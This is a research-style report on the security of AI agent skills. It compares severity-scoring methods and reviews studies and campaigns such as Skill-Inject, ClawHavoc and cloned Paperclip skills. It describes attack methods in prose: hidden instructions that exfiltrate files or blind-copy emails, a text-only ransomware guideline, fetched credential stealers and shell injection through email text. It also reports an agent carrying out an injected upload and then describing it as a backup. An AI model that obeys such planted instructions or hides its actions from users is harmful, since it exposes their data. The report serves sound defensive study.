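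The base score describes the flaw itself, and further scores adjust it for the state of known attacks and for local conditions. For example, a company that puts the affected program behind a login can justify a lower score than the published one. NVIDIA publishes only the base score for flaws in its own products, using version 3.1 of the scoring system. It warns that its assessment reflects an average across many installed systems and may not match the true risk of a particular one, and it encourages customers to calculate the local score themselves.

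### What AIVSS adds for agents

OWASP built its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on the idea that an agent makes an ordinary flaw worse. An attacker who tricks a passive reporting tool into revealing a database gets some data. If the tool is an agent, it may read the data, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor without further help. The current version is 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced in March. Its formula is

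AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself. *T* is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong, tested protection.

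The ten factors raise the CVSS score part of the way to 10. According to the security company Lakera, an earlier version of the formula averaged the CVSS score with the agent score, so a low agent score could reduce the result for a severe flaw. In version 0.8, only the protection factor can lower the result.

AIVSS raises low CVSS scores the most. OWASP's example of an attacker who slowly shifts an assistant's goals goes from 2.1 to 7.1. For such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, because fixing the small underlying flaw would change little. This advice is useful, but the formula crowds scores near the top of the scale. The ten worked examples include three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low under CVSS, but seven Critical and three High under AIVSS.

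The protection factor alone can lower even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 to 6.7, or Medium, if the assessor accepts the protection as strong. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong protection provisional and says it was set by agreement within the project, pending data from real deployments.

OWASP also tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores in the same band as equal, because a step from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and takes a percentage of the remainder, which is hard to justify if the steps are unequal.

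### The calendar skill under each method

The two versions of the calendar skill show how far these methods diverge. The scores rest on a few assumptions.

For the highest-finding rule, we assume that SkillScan matches only the unpinned package in version A, the more lenient of the two readings described earlier.

For SkillSpector, we assume that a Python script runs the shell command containing the token. Version A has a High finding for running an outside command, a Medium one for declaring no permissions, and a Low one for the package. Version B adds two High findings, one for hidden instructions and one for instructions to send data out. The formula in the code also needs confidence values, and the table uses 0.9 for all of them.

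For SARS, version A gets 3 for instruction risk because strangers' text reaches the agent unfiltered. It gets 2 each for data and chaining, and 0 each for irreversibility and blast radius. Version B also gets 0 for blast radius, but 3 for everything else.

CVSS scores a specific attack. For version A, the attack is a hostile invitation sent over the internet. It is difficult to carry out, requires no privileges, works only if the user asks for a summary, and causes serious loss of confidentiality and integrity. One of OWASP's examples has the same answers to the CVSS questions and scores 7.4. Version B uses OWASP's answers for a compromised software library, which score 9.3.

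The AIVSS calculation assumes the agent is Claude Code, with some approvals still required. The agent scores 1 for tools, natural language, unpredictability and running code it has written, 0.5 for autonomy, context, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other two factors. *F* is therefore 6. The other settings are the defaults.

| Method | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest finding (SkillScan) | Low only = Low | Higher of Low and High = High |
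| SkillSpector, documented formula | (25 + 10 + 5) × 1.3 = 52, High | (25 + 10 + 5 + 25 + 25) × 1.3 = 117, cut to 100, Critical |
| SkillSpector, formula in the code | 0.9 × (25 × 1.3 + 10 + 5) = 42, Medium | 0.9 × (25 × 1.3 + 10 + 5 + 25 + 25) = 87, Critical |
| SARS | (6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 2.7 = 4.8, Medium | (6 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 0 + 6) / 2.7 = 7.8, High |
| CVSS 4.0 | 7.4, High | 9.3, Critical |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 7.4 + 2.6 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 8.9, High | 9.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 9.7, Critical |

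Every method ranks version B above version A, but their ratings of version A range from Low to High. SkillSpector's documented formula produces a recommendation not to install version A, while the formula in its code produces only a recommendation to use caution.

The methods also score different things. Version A's most dangerous feature is that it reads invitations from strangers. The CVSS score is based entirely on this feature, but it adds nothing to the scores in the first three rows because neither scanner has a pattern that clearly covers it. The largest part of version A's SkillSpector score comes from running an outside command, which many legitimate scripts also do.

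Small changes in the answers also affect the score. If the user approves shell commands for the whole session, an assessor might raise autonomy from 0.5 to 1. *F* would then become 6.5 and version A's AIVSS score would become 9.0, which is Critical. Under OWASP's advice, version A would count as equal to version B, even though version A contains no hostile lines.

### Why CVSS fits hostile packages poorly

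CVSS is built around an attacker exploiting a flaw in someone else's program. In version B, the skill's author is the attacker and the package carries out the attack, so several of the CVSS questions have no clear answer. The author needs no privileges beforehand because the user grants them by installing the skill. It is also unclear whether the attack requires the user to do something. OWASP answered no for the compromised library because its code runs when the agent starts, but version B does nothing until someone asks for a summary.

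CVSS doesn't measure intent either. A tool built in good faith but with a serious flaw could get the same 9.3 as version B, even though the flawed tool needs to be fixed and version B has to be removed.

Hossain and colleagues have some evidence that CVSS scores come out too low. The language model they use as a judge also answers the CVSS questions for each skill. The mean base score was 1.84 for skills in the data exposure category and 2.30 for those in the supply chain category, both Low, and no category averaged above 4.54. They attribute the low scores to CVSS not measuring how easily text can hijack an agent. That is plausible, but some of the shortfall may come from errors in the model's answers.

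The model can also score a skill too high. It gave a desktop automation skill called windows-control the maximum score of 10.0, partly on the grounds that attackers were already exploiting it. The platform only reads a skill's files, so it could not have observed any attacks.

Defenders of CVSS usually argue that the base score was never meant to measure everything. NVIDIA describes it as covering the intrinsic characteristics of a vulnerability, leaves customers to calculate their own local risk, and reserves the right to depart from the score when it misses something important. Hossain and colleagues criticise CVSS but keep it alongside SARS because security teams already base their tickets, deadlines and release rules on it.

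Adjusting for local conditions answers the complaint about context fairly well, but it doesn't help much with hostile packages, because there is still nowhere to record that the author is the attacker. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, examined whether the version 3 equation captures the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. Even perfect agreement would show only that the equation reproduces their judgement about software flaws. Somebody has to decide whether a package like version B is malicious before a CVSS score is useful.

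## Hostile instructions and hostile code

An attack inside an extension can be text that the agent follows or code that the computer runs. Taxonomies usually rank both highest, for two reasons. The first is that they indicate malicious intent, since no honest author needs a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger or a script that steals passwords.

The second reason is that a malicious skill can give its author control of the agent once someone installs it, whereas attackers of ordinary software usually have to find a flaw first. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says installation gives the skill complete control over the agent's identity, including any accounts the agent is logged in to. That is roughly true of an agent running without restrictions on a laptop, but approvals and sandboxes can greatly reduce the skill's control.

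### How one line redirects an agent

*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) showed how to abuse agent skills in October 2025, the same month the format appeared. The researchers took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, ran the script and reported that it had made a backup.

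Claude Code did ask for permission to run the Python commands needed to edit slides, but the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. Their approval of harmless commands then also covered the malicious script. The attack therefore requires a user who doesn't read the skill's files and doesn't want to confirm every command, as is probably true of many users.

The same skill failed on Claude's website, where the sandbox blocked the upload because it allowed network traffic only to package managers. The researchers then had the skill put a link in Claude's answer whose web address contained a password from the last slide. Anyone who opened the link would leak the password despite the sandbox's restrictions.

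### Why instructions in a skill are harder to separate

An order addressed to an AI agent looks out of place in a recipe or a news article. Many defences rely on this, either by detecting instructions in material that should contain only data or by training the model to ignore them.

These defences don't work on a skill because a skill consists of instructions, most of which the agent should follow. The defence has to find the bad ones, and whether an instruction is bad may depend on facts outside the file. For example, an instruction to share a summary with the team is fine for public documentation but leaks information if the agent is working with confidential files. Li and colleagues consider a skill's description too weak a specification to check its instructions against.

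Attackers also have less work to do with skills. An attack hidden in an email or a website may need many rounds of adjustment before a model follows it, but Schmotz and colleagues only had to write a plausible line. However, reviewers can read a skill's text before installation, whereas they can't check in advance what a web page will contain next week.

### Success rates across models

*Skill-Inject*, a later benchmark by Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), has 202 pairs of an attack and a user task across 23 skills. No agent should ever carry out the obvious attacks, such as deleting the user's files, but the contextual attacks, such as the backup, could be legitimate in some organisations.

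The table shows how often the obvious attacks succeeded. In the second column, an attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of five attempts, which varied the skill, the user's task and the position of the hostile line. The columns cover different sets of attacks, so figures are better compared within a column than between columns.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five attempts |
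|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently. *Skill-Inject* concludes that larger models won't solve the problem, and Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did have the lowest rate on a single attempt. But the rates range from 8.5% to 68.3%, so the same malicious skill is far more dangerous with some models than with others, and a severity label attached to the skill can't show that difference.

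A low attack success rate doesn't always mean the agent is resistant either. According to *SkillHarm*, another benchmark of attacks through skills, many attacks fail only because the agent never engages with the poisoned file.

Contextual attacks succeeded between 41.0% and 79.0% of the time when the agent had no policy to follow. These figures are harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't know the company's rules may reasonably make the backup. A system prompt that forbids the action provides a clearer test, and it reduced the average success rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker added one sentence to the skill's description, the rate rose again to 43.7%. In the 2025 demonstration, it made no difference whether the hostile line was in the description or the body, but that was a much smaller test. Reviewers should probably read the description as carefully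 as the body.

Beurer-Kellner also worked on Snyk's taxonomy, so *Skill-Inject* isn't fully independent support for Snyk's ranking of prompt injection.

### How text and code work together

In many attacks, the instructions get the agent to run a program, and the program does what the agent might have refused to do. *Skill-Inject* compared attacks written out in SKILL.md with attacks hidden in a script. Scripts raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones, often because the model ran the script without checking it. A script also looks less suspicious to the user, who sees a call to a backup program instead of an upload to an unknown address.

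An attack can also consist entirely of text. One of the benchmark's attacks is the seventh guideline in a skill for Python programming, placed after ordinary advice about testing and documentation. It tells the agent to lock the user's documents in archives with random passwords, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals. This is ransomware, but there is no separate program for an antivirus scanner to examine.

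Hostile code can also be downloaded from outside the package, which is why Snyk has a separate Critical class for suspicious downloads. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examines 82 malicious skills that each hid a payload behind a harmless cover story. The largest group was 34 malicious installers, whose setup step runs a hostile command or program, often one downloaded from an external source.

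### Malicious skills in the wild

Most scans count suspicious patterns, but in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to count attacks by running the skills. They collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026 and used fixed rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded the skill's behavior. Of the 762 that triggered an alarm, two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

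The 157 are a minimum. The researchers also checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and classed 1.9% as attacks they had missed, which would mean about 80 more skills across all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that hadn't gone off within the 60 seconds. If all such candidates were attacks, the true total would be around 4,000, but a trigger that never fired is weak evidence of malice.

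Of the confirmed skills, 115 (73.2%) had functions that a user could not have guessed from the documentation. The most common was contacting an undisclosed network address. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to blind-copy the attacker on messages without telling the user.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, but all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. The study's averages therefore reflect that publisher's template as much as malicious skills in general. Excluding that publisher leaves 72 malicious skills, or about 0.07% of the collection.

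At least one of those 72 could well be a copy of the researchers' own example from the 2025 demonstration, rather than a criminal's work. It is called Full Upload Injected PPTX, and it copies a PowerPoint skill and adds three lines that run a script named `file_backup.py`. The demonstration used the same kind of skill and a script with the same name, and its code is public.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84.2% of the 632 hostile elements in SKILL.md files. Their description of this as a natural-language attack surface is a bit misleading, because SKILL.md can also contain shell commands. Their four patterns for manipulating the agent through instructions make up only 33.1% of the total, so at least half of all the hostile elements were in SKILL.md but belonged to other patterns, such as downloading and running a script.

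Estimates of how often attackers combine text and code depend on what counts as prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code in all of Snyk's 76 confirmed malicious skills and prompt injection in 91% of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues found only eight skills (5.1%) that both ran remote scripts and overrode the agent's instructions. They define override narrowly and put subtler steering of the agent in a separate pattern, rated Medium. Snyk's prompt injection class covers any deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose.

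They also warn that sorting by severity will miss the most sophisticated attacks. In their data, High and Critical findings make up 71.4% of the findings in basic malicious skills and 60.3% in advanced ones. But advanced skills average 7.3 findings and basic ones average 2.8, which works out to about 4.4 serious findings per advanced skill and 2.0 per basic one. A gate that acts on the worst finding should therefore have more chances to stop an advanced skill, provided its scanner can recognise the findings.

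### The ClawHavoc campaign

That study did not cover ClawHub. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi describes auditing all 2,857 skills then on the registry with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi found 341 malicious skills and gave the name ClawHavoc to a group of 335 that used nearly identical tactics.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, software updaters and misspelled versions of ClawHub's own program. Their documentation looked professional but listed a "prerequisite" to install first. The skills contained only instructions for fetching the malware. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

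Published counts of the malicious skills on ClawHub differ widely. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by a Chinese security company, gives at least 1,184.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341, including 335 from ClawHavoc | The 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 76 confirmed by hand | 3,984, including deleted skills |
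| Antiy CERT | 5 February | At least 1,184 | Every skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 |

The looser figure of "over 300" fits either 335 or 341. OWASP overcounts by six when it attributes all 341 to the campaign, because Koi describes six of them as separate attacks. One of the six was a working search tool with a backdoor around line 180 of its code.

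Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 covers malicious skills in general, including those ClawHub had already removed. Li and colleagues treat it as the size of the ClawHavoc campaign, and report that twelve accounts published all 1,184 skills, with one account responsible for 677. Many of these skills may not be among the 2,857 that Koi counted, so the 41% obtained by dividing the two numbers is not the malicious share of ClawHub. By Koi's own figures, that share was 11.9% at the start of February and 7.7% two weeks later. It fell because the registry grew faster than the number of malicious skills, which more than doubled.

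Snyk's count of 76 is low partly because its researchers, according to Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026), had no time to review every flagged skill by hand. Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. The registries were similar in size, so most of the difference from Koi's 341 probably comes from the audits' methods and exact dates.

Other collections also suggest that attacks come in bursts from a few sources. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns, which mostly used methods already known from malicious software packages. *MalSkills* (2026) covers about 150,000 skills from seven registries, including ClawHub, and confirms 400 as malicious, or roughly 0.3%. The registry and the week therefore heavily affect how likely a user is to encounter a malicious skill, but not how much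 damage installing one would do.

### When an honest skill reads hostile text

Indirect injection can happen even when a skill's author is honest. Version A of the calendar skill is exposed to it every time someone sends the user an invitation. Snyk rates hidden instructions Critical because they are a sign of compromise, but rates reading third-party content only Medium because it just leaves the skill exposed.

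There are also practical reasons for the lower level. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 17.7% of ClawHub skills and nine of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh read third-party content. If Snyk rated this ability Critical, the number of ClawHub skills with a Critical finding would rise from 534 to between about 700 and 1,240, depending on how many of the skills that read such content already have one. A registry that held all of them for review would delay many useful skills, and reviewers would often find nothing to correct. Blocking a skill with a hidden instruction to steal files, by contrast, has almost no effect on honest users.

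Li and colleagues think indirect injection is also easier to defend against, because an agent can treat everything it retrieves as untrusted. It can't treat the skill's own instructions that way and still use the skill. Even so, an agent can't reliably tell data from instructions.

The argument against Medium is that both versions can cause the same harm. An agent that follows a hostile invitation read by version A has the same files, access token and network connection as one running version B. Removing a malicious skill from the registry prevents new installations, but an honest skill stays available, and anyone who can send an invitation can try again.

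Evidence on how often this happens with skills is thin. Li and colleagues cite *Skill-Inject* as a demonstration, but its main experiments put the attacks in the skill's own files. Li and colleagues also describe a June 2026 test in which researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents through a skill that contained nothing malicious and passed every scanner. The skill sent agents to an outside documentation page, where the researchers put hostile instructions after the skill had passed review. The test shows how much damage fetched text can do, but the researchers controlled both the skill and the page, so it isn't a case of a stranger exploiting an honest skill.

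If severity means only how bad the outcome would be, Medium is too low. As a guide to what needs attention first, Medium is reasonable for access to third-party content on its own, because an attacker still has to place the text and the agent still has to follow it. The rating is much harder to justify when the agent has the whole lethal trifecta. A skill that reads forecasts from a national weather service and has no access to private data is a small risk. Version A has the key to the user's calendar and reads messages from anyone who knows the user's address, but Snyk's class for third-party content rates both skills Medium.

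## Unverified dependencies and content fetched after installation

Many skills rely on things outside the package, such as software libraries, installation scripts or further instructions on a website. A reviewer who reads every file in such a skill still hasn't read everything the agent will run or follow. The taxonomies rate dependencies anywhere from Low to Critical. Splitting the danger into five cases makes it easier to rate.

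| Case | What still has to happen before anyone is harmed | Reasonable severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned package | Somebody publishes a hostile version | Low for a widely used package, Medium for an obscure one |
| Package with a known flaw | An attacker's input reaches the flaw | Low until somebody shows that it can, then the severity of the flaw itself |
| Lookalike or hijacked package | Only installation or first use | Critical once confirmed |
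| Code fetched at run time | Whoever controls the address changes the code | High |
| Instructions fetched at run time | Whoever controls the address changes the text, and the agent obeys it | High |

### Unpinned packages

If a script names a package without a version, the installer usually fetches the newest one. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* shows how an attacker could use this. In its example, a skill for formatting code contains a Python script with a comment at the top that lists a package called `halo4`. The skill tells the agent to start the script with the tool `uv`, which reads the comment, downloads the latest `halo4` and runs all the code without further prompts. `halo4` is harmless when the skill is reviewed, but its owner, who also wrote the skill, later publishes a hostile version, and the skill's next users run it.

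An honest author could write the same comment. The argument for a Low rating is that an outsider would first have to take over the package. That argument is weaker for an obscure package published only by the skill's author, who can already replace it.

Pinning means naming one exact version, such as `requests==2.31.0` instead of `requests>=2.25.0`. A hash is stricter. It is a fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different one. The installer calculates the hash of whatever it has downloaded and stops if it doesn't match the recorded value. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* recommends hashes for nested dependencies too, meaning the packages that other packages need. (The two hashes in its example are three characters too long, so nobody should copy them.)

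### Lookalike and hijacked packages

A hash guarantees that users get the same file the author chose, but it doesn't protect them if the author chose the wrong file. OWASP describes a skill for summarising YouTube videos that installs a backdoor by importing `yutube-dl-core`, a misspelled imitation of a legitimate package, even though the skill's own files look clean. Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account and publish a malicious version under a trusted name. SafeDep adds a method specific to AI, in which a language model writing a skill includes the name of a package that doesn't exist and an attacker then registers that name.

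In all of these cases the hostile code is already in place and runs with the script's permissions, so Critical is the right severity for a confirmed case. But a scanner often detects only that one package's name resembles another's, and many legitimate packages have similar names. Such a finding has high severity but low confidence, and a reviewer can often resolve it by checking who publishes the package and how long it has existed.

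### Code fetched at run time

A skill can also bypass package managers and download a script directly, as with `curl | bash`. Such a script usually has no version number to pin.

Snyk's scan offers some evidence of how often skills with unverifiable dependencies are malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found these dependencies, a class that covers remote code and remote instructions, in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. About 115 skills had them, and around 16 of those, or one in seven, were confirmed malicious.

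However, all 76 confirmed malicious skills also triggered the detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads, so the dependency finding alone didn't expose any of them. This supports Snyk's Medium rating if severity is meant to show whether a skill is malicious today. The rating doesn't show whether a skill will become malicious later, because a scan can't detect future changes.

High seems the better rating because the possible damage is the same as from malicious code in the package, and the author can cause it alone. The finding is also rare enough that a registry could review every case, which it could hardly do for the much larger group of skills that read third-party content. If the skill checks the script against a recorded hash before running it, the script is no more dangerous than a pinned package.

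### Instructions fetched at run time

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its heartbeat skill runs every few hours without supervision. Each time, the agent fetches a small file from Moltbook's website to check the version number. If the number has changed, the agent downloads a new SKILL.md and a new heartbeat file, overwrites its own copies, and follows the new instructions from then on.

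Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the skill downloads its instructions again on every run. Going by the text they publish, it does so only when the version number changes, but the operator sets that number and can trigger a download by changing it. The operator, or anyone who took over the website, could redirect every agent that has the skill by editing a few files. A registry could not scan the new text, because it goes straight from the website to the user's disk. The researchers report no hostile update.

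The heartbeat skill is more dangerous than one that only reads web pages, because it instructs the agent to follow the downloaded text as its own instructions. Version A of the calendar skill has the same weakness in its weekly download.

Hashes work on text as well as on code, so OWASP goes too far when it says that code-integrity controls cannot pin or verify external documentation. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* recommends copying outside documents into the package at publication, or recording a hash and checking it every time the agent loads them. That would suit a style guide that rarely changes, but not the heartbeat skill, whose deliberate updates would all fail the check. For such skills, publishing updates through the registry is better because the registry can then scan them.

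### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

Even a skill with no outside dependencies can change after review, because many registries deliver whatever is in the author's repository at the time. An attacker exploited this on skills.sh in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account named karli-paperclip, which impersonated the makers of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The Paperclip skills developed as follows:

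- 2 July: The attacker copies Paperclip's whole repository under a nearly identical organisation name.
- 5 July: The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the originals.
- 6 July: Hostile code enters a server program in the same repository, but the skill files remain clean.
- 11 July: The attacker adds a hostile setup guide in seven places. The skills are on the registry's trending list that day.
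- 2 August: Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

On 5 July, the skill files contained nothing wrong for a reviewer to find, and the only warning sign was the publisher's name.

The setup guide for agents listed the attacker's repository as the only supported source for Paperclip. It also included a command that downloaded a script from the attacker's server with certificate checks switched off, ran it and deleted it. The script collected passwords and keys. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and referred to the guide, so someone who reread only those files after 11 July could still have missed the command.

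The displayed install count for the family passed 1.7 million, but Zenity Labs warns that this count doesn't represent separate users and that the number of victims is unknown. Many installations may never have run the command, because agents were supposed to open the guide only when Paperclip had to be installed or started.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the attackers waited for downloads to accumulate before they attacked. But they waited only six days, and the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six skills on 11 July. Most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the skills had turned malicious, so the attackers gained more from three weeks without detection than from the initial harmless period.

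Researchers detected the same attacker more quickly on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The account uploaded credential stealers there on 13 and 20 July, and researchers spotted them in under two hours and within one hour, respectively. The stealers were in the packages' own code, where malware researchers already look, whereas the skills contained only a plausible setup guide.

A hash of the whole skill, recorded on 5 July, would have revealed the change on 11 July. It would have to cover every file, as OWASP recommends for signatures, because the command wasn't in SKILL.md. A changed hash doesn't show whether the new content is hostile, so somebody still has to read it. Removing a skill from the registry doesn't delete installed copies. Users must do that themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

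### How researchers tested accidental flaws on ClawHub

The remaining case is a package with a known flaw, which, unlike the others, can arise by accident. The best evidence on it comes from *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. They collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and investigated which accidental flaws an attacker could exploit in practice.

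In this threat model, the skill's author is honest and the attacker controls only material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

In the first screening, software compared the skills' dependencies with a public database of known flaws and traced whether input from the agent could reach dangerous operations in the skills' own Python or JavaScript code. It also searched for risky installation instructions and for skills that print credentials, a problem that falls under the handling of secrets.

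One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by the four main detectors, and a second independently labelled samples. They agreed almost perfectly about dependencies. For flaws in skills' own code, their agreement was only 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. More than half of those disagreements were about whether the agent or the person running the software sets a particular environment variable.

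The team also attacked 40 flagged cases in a sandbox and tried 200 flagged skills with a live agent.

### Known flaws in dependencies

In the registry, 1,555 skills (3.2%) relied on a dependency version with a known flaw. They make up 49.6% of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies could be resolved to exact versions, a small group because most skills list no dependencies. The true share of the registry could be higher, since 69.6% of the skills that use npm, the JavaScript package manager, lack the lock file (a list of exact versions) that the scanner needed.

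In 78.3% of affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. The share is 57.1% when counting only versions the author pinned. The typical flaw in this group had been public for 676 days, and a corrected version nearly always existed.

Much of the problem comes from careless pinning. Some authors saved a list of every package on their computer and published it with the skill. Five authors' lists account for 85.8% of the vulnerable exact versions in Python skills, and one author copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. Pinning protects a skill from later malicious versions of a package but also prevents it from receiving fixes. After six months, authors had removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had released an update. Across the whole registry, 43% of skills had released an update, which gives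 an idea of how often reviewers would have to repeat their work.

Few of these flaws were within an attacker's reach.

| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Depend on a version with a known flaw | 1,555 |
| Reviewed by hand | 1,419 |
| Import the affected package when they run | 627 |
| Let agent input reach the vulnerable function | 47 |
| Have a reachable flaw of a type that matters for agents, such as running an attacker's code | 5 |

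The 47 skills are 3.0% of the affected skills, or 3.3% of those reviewed. Fifteen of them use a version of `requests` that can leak a password, but only if the user keeps passwords in a particular file. Others can crash or hang when they open a malformed file, which is a minor problem for a skill that summarizes a calendar. In the sandbox, the team failed to exploit any of the 14 dependency flaws it tried.

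### Flaws in the skills' own code

The code scan flagged 848 skills, and the manual review confirmed that 315 had a path from agent input to an operation that runs commands or code. An extended search later added 32.

One confirmed skill helps people read e-books. It sends excerpts to a language model, asks for a Python function that will find the chapters, and runs whatever the model returns. An attacker can hide an instruction in a book's text so that the model adds hostile code to the function. The skill works as its author intended throughout, and the attack involves no malicious package.

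In the sandbox, 21 of 22 such flaws could be exploited. The exception was a database flaw in a skill that rejected the hostile input at once. Li, Guo and colleagues chose these cases partly to cover different kinds of flaw, so this rate isn't an estimate for the whole registry. The test shows that the flaws are real, but because the sandbox supplied the hostile input itself, it doesn't show that an agent would pass such input along.

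### Installation instructions

A skill can ship an installation script, but the agent's software doesn't run it automatically, so the instructions in SKILL.md matter more. After correcting for false alarms, Li, Guo and colleagues estimate that 910 skills have a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, compared with 40 that have one in an installation script. A scanner that checks only the scripts would miss nearly all of these skills.

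Confidence in a match also depends on its location in SKILL.md. Under headings about installation or setup, 95.0% of `curl | bash` matches were genuine instructions, compared with 48.2% elsewhere in the file. The pattern for putting secrets into environment variables produced 2,232 of the 3,440 raw matches, mostly by flagging security warnings and placeholders.

The team didn't test whether agents carry out these instructions, so the 910 skills are exposed to harm but may not have caused any. They make up 1.9% of the registry and are few enough to review.

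### What the live agent did

For the live test, Li, Guo and colleagues randomly selected 200 of the skills flagged for flaws in their own code. They hid a harmless test command in outside content and let an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, use each skill. The agent ran the hidden command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%).

In nearly all of those cases, the skill wasn't at fault. Suppose an email gives the destination of a trip as `$(command)`. The agent copies this text into the line that starts a travel skill and passes the line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats anything in `$( )` as a command and runs it before the skill starts. This would happen even if the skill were flawless, and 56 of the 97 skills had no confirmed flaw.

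To separate the two routes, the team repeated the 97 attacks with a tool that starts programs without a shell. Only ten, or 5.0% of the sample, still worked, all through confirmed flaws in the skills.

The 5.0% rate understates how often the agent triggered real flaws, because 130 of the 200 sampled skills were false alarms. Among the 70 skills with a confirmed flaw, the agent triggered it in ten, or 14.3%. In another 13, the agent reached the flaw but a required package was missing, and the team didn't try them again. If the agent had triggered all 13, the rate would be 33%.

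The 48.5% can't be used to rate skills because it mostly measures the agent's own shell tool. Replacing that tool, without changing any skill, cut the success rate for repeats of the 97 attacks from 94.8% to 10.3%. Newer models may also pass on fewer hostile values. In a small pilot, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were obviously code but still passed on values that looked like ordinary arguments.

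### Whether a skill's own flaws should outrank dependency alerts

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that registries should put flaws in a skill's own code ahead of dependency alerts. The gap between the two is clear when the same tests are compared. The headline numbers, 5.0% and 3.0%, are close, but they come from different tests.

| Test | Flaws in the skill's own code | Known flaws in dependencies |
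|---|---|---|
| Manual review finds that agent input reaches the flaw | 315 of 848 flagged skills (37.1%) | 47 of 1,419 (3.3%) |
| Attack works in the sandbox | 21 of 22 | 0 of 14 |
| Live agent triggers a confirmed flaw | 10 of 70 (14.3%) | Not tested |

The severity of the flaws also supports their conclusion. A confirmed flaw in a skill's own code lets an attacker run commands as the user, while most of the reachable dependency flaws are much less serious. The recommendation is therefore a sound default for accidental flaws. A registry with a few hours for this work would prevent more harm by checking the 848 skills flagged for their own code than by asking 1,555 authors to update their packages.

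The five skills with a reachable and serious dependency flaw are exceptions and belong near the top of the list, so reachability is a better criterion than the flaw's location. The study's attacker works only through content that the agent reads, but one of the 14 dependency flaws in the sandbox was open to a different attacker, who could connect to the skill over the network and crash it. Extensions that run as servers, including many MCP servers, would be more exposed to such flaws, though the study doesn't cover MCP servers.

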